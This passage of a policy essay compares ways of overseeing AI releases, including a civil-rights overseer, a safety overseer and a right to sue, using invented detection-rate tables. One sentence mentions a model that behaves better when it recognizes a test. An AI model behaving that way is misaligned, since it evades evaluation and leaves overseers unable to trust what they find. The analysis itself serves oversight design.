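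The AI Act has something like separate seats. The California committee describes a structure that includes EU representatives, independent AI experts and an advisory group of companies and nonprofits. These seats have unequal power. An alert from the experts can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, while the advisory group only advises. A rights seat modeled on the advisory group would give its holder about as much influence as rights groups had during the drafting of the code.

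Giving both overseers the power to block releases would also mean blocking more harmless models. If each wrongly blocks 5 percent of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. A quick hearing would limit the delay for wrongly blocked models. Someone would also have to assign the risks that neither overseer covers, such as the delusions that grew during long conversations with ChatGPT.

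Under the limited seat, a civil-rights organization would do the work it has the best claim to and the most relevant skills for, with data access to match. It could run paired-résumé tests before release, use internal access to look for a less discriminatory version of the model, and obtain outcome data from the developer's customers. It would not see the results of weapons tests, so its staff would need no security clearances and could tell members most of what they found.

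Blocks on particular uses are harder to enforce. A developer can forbid customers from using its model to screen tenants until the overseer approves, but a landlord can still paste applications into a general chatbot and ask which applicant to choose. The restriction would work best against companies that openly sell screening products.

A right to complain and sue needs the least administrative structure and has the best record of making companies and public bodies change. Robert Williams and the plaintiffs who sued Facebook both won lasting rules this way. The right can also accompany any of the other arrangements, and probably should, so that a group doesn't have to give it up in exchange for access, as happened with Upstart.

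A civil-rights organization without technical staff could commission evaluators, but this would not make up for a lack of judgment. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the board that supervises American accounting firms, which could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. That would make it much easier for the organization to choose a competent contractor. But after the contractor reported, the organization would still have to decide whether to hold the model back, and it has no mandate to make that decision.

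The limited seat and a right to sue suit these organizations best, provided that another body examines catastrophic risks. Without such a body, developers would still be left to manage the gravest dangers largely by themselves.

### What two overseers would find

Some invented numbers show what a second overseer adds. Suppose a civil-rights overseer finds 60 percent of the discrimination flaws in new models and 5 percent of the catastrophic ones. A safety overseer finds 10 percent and 50 percent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw is

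1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are their separate rates. For discrimination flaws, this is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9), or 64 percent. The last row of the table assumes that the two overseers share a single budget and that halving an overseer's budget halves each of its rates.

| | Discrimination flaws found | Catastrophic flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-rights overseer alone | 60% | 5% |
| Safety overseer alone | 10% | 50% |
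| Both, with full budgets | 64% | 52.5% |
| Both, sharing one budget | 34% | 27% |

With two full budgets, nearly all the benefit comes from each overseer doing its own job. A second opinion from the other overseer adds only 4 points to detection of discrimination and 2.5 to detection of catastrophe. If there is only one budget, replacing a civil-rights overseer with a pair that shares it lowers discrimination detection by 26 points and raises catastrophe detection by 22.

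Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each kind of flaw is. Suppose there are 100 of each, and a catastrophic flaw is w times as bad as a discrimination flaw. The civil-rights overseer then scores 60 + 5w, the safety overseer 10 + 50w, and the pair about 34 + 27w. The civil-rights overseer scores highest if w is below about 1.1 and the safety overseer if it is higher, so the pair is never the best choice. Since a catastrophic flaw could kill millions of people, by this arithmetic all the money would go to safety.

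There are two good reasons not to follow it. The first is that people have a legal right not to suffer discrimination, even when a worse danger exists. A government that stopped looking for biased models would not only accept worse results but also abandon an obligation.

The other reason is that halving a budget may not halve what an overseer finds, because testers often find the easiest flaws first. If each overseer kept 70 percent of its detection rates on half the money, the pair would find 46 percent of discrimination flaws and 37 percent of catastrophic ones. The pair would then beat either single overseer when w is between roughly 0.4 and 2.8. But halving a budget could also cut detection by more than half. For example, an overseer that can no longer afford a biologist may find almost no biological dangers.

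A bigger budget avoids most of this problem. A levy could pay for both overseers, so it would be strange to ration detection so tightly.

The calculation also assumes that the overseers make mistakes independently, but both could rely on the same company documents or test a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. In the worst case, the weaker overseer finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds, and the combined rates fall from 64 to 60 percent and from 52.5 to 50 percent.

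That is a small loss, because these two overseers would have checked little of each other's work anyway. Correlated errors do far more damage when a regulator is relying on a second opinion. Two safety evaluators that each find half of the catastrophic flaws would together find 75 percent if their errors were independent, but only 50 percent if they always missed the same ones. If a developer hides all evidence of one flaw in five from outsiders, no number of evaluators of any kind can find more than 80 percent of the flaws. In that case, a legal power to demand records would help more than another evaluator.

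### Do the same failings cause both kinds of harm?

If careless companies produce both biased models and dangerous ones, an overseer that finds one problem can warn that the other is more likely. The civil-rights overseer would then be more useful against catastrophe than its 5 percent detection rate suggests.

The argument is plausible, because a company that rushes its releases, ignores its testers or lets product managers overrule its reviewers will probably do so whatever the test is about. Auditors therefore have another reason to examine a whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked California to require developers to disclose how they plan to respond if a serious risk materializes, and someone investigating bias could use those plans as readily as someone investigating weapons. The EU code also lists discriminatory bias as a possible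 source of systemic risk, alongside lawlessness and misalignment with human intent.

The strength of the warning depends on what the overseer has found. As another invented example, suppose that 30 percent of developers are careless. A careless developer has a 10 percent chance of releasing a model with a catastrophic flaw, and a careful one has a 2 percent chance. Before anyone investigates, a developer picked at random has a 4.4 percent chance of releasing such a model.

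| What the civil-rights overseer finds | How often at careless developers | How often at careful developers | Chance of a catastrophic flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 4.4% |
| A biased model | 60% | 30% | 5.7% |
| No bias | 40% | 70% | 3.6% |
| Concealed test results | 40% | 2% | 9.2% |

A biased model is very weak evidence that its developer is careless, because careful developers produce biased models too. Karvonen and Marks found sizable racial gaps in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so such a gap does little to distinguish one company from another. For the same reason, a test that finds no bias is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Concealment is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because careful developers rarely do it.

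The two dangers can also arise in different ways. A biased hiring model performs its task badly, while a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen may be performing very well. Better training could reduce the first problem and worsen the second, so bias scores could improve as the model became more dangerous. A disparity in hiring may also result from the employer's choice of cut-off score, which gives no information about how the developer stores its model's weights.

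Examining a model for discrimination also means considering different users than examining it for weapons risks. The second draft of the EU code excluded deliberate misuse from its category of discrimination, so an examiner would have asked what happens when employers use the model in ordinary ways. Someone examining weapons risks has to consider the worst user among several hundred million. A developer could treat those employers scrupulously and still not know what that user was doing.

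The overseers should therefore tell each other about skipped tests, missing records and pressure on staff, but neither should treat the other's verdict on a model as evidence about the risks it oversees. Some of the safety overseer's findings would be classified, but it could still report that a developer had skipped a required test without describing the test. The civil-rights overseer would then know to ask for the developer's bias records.
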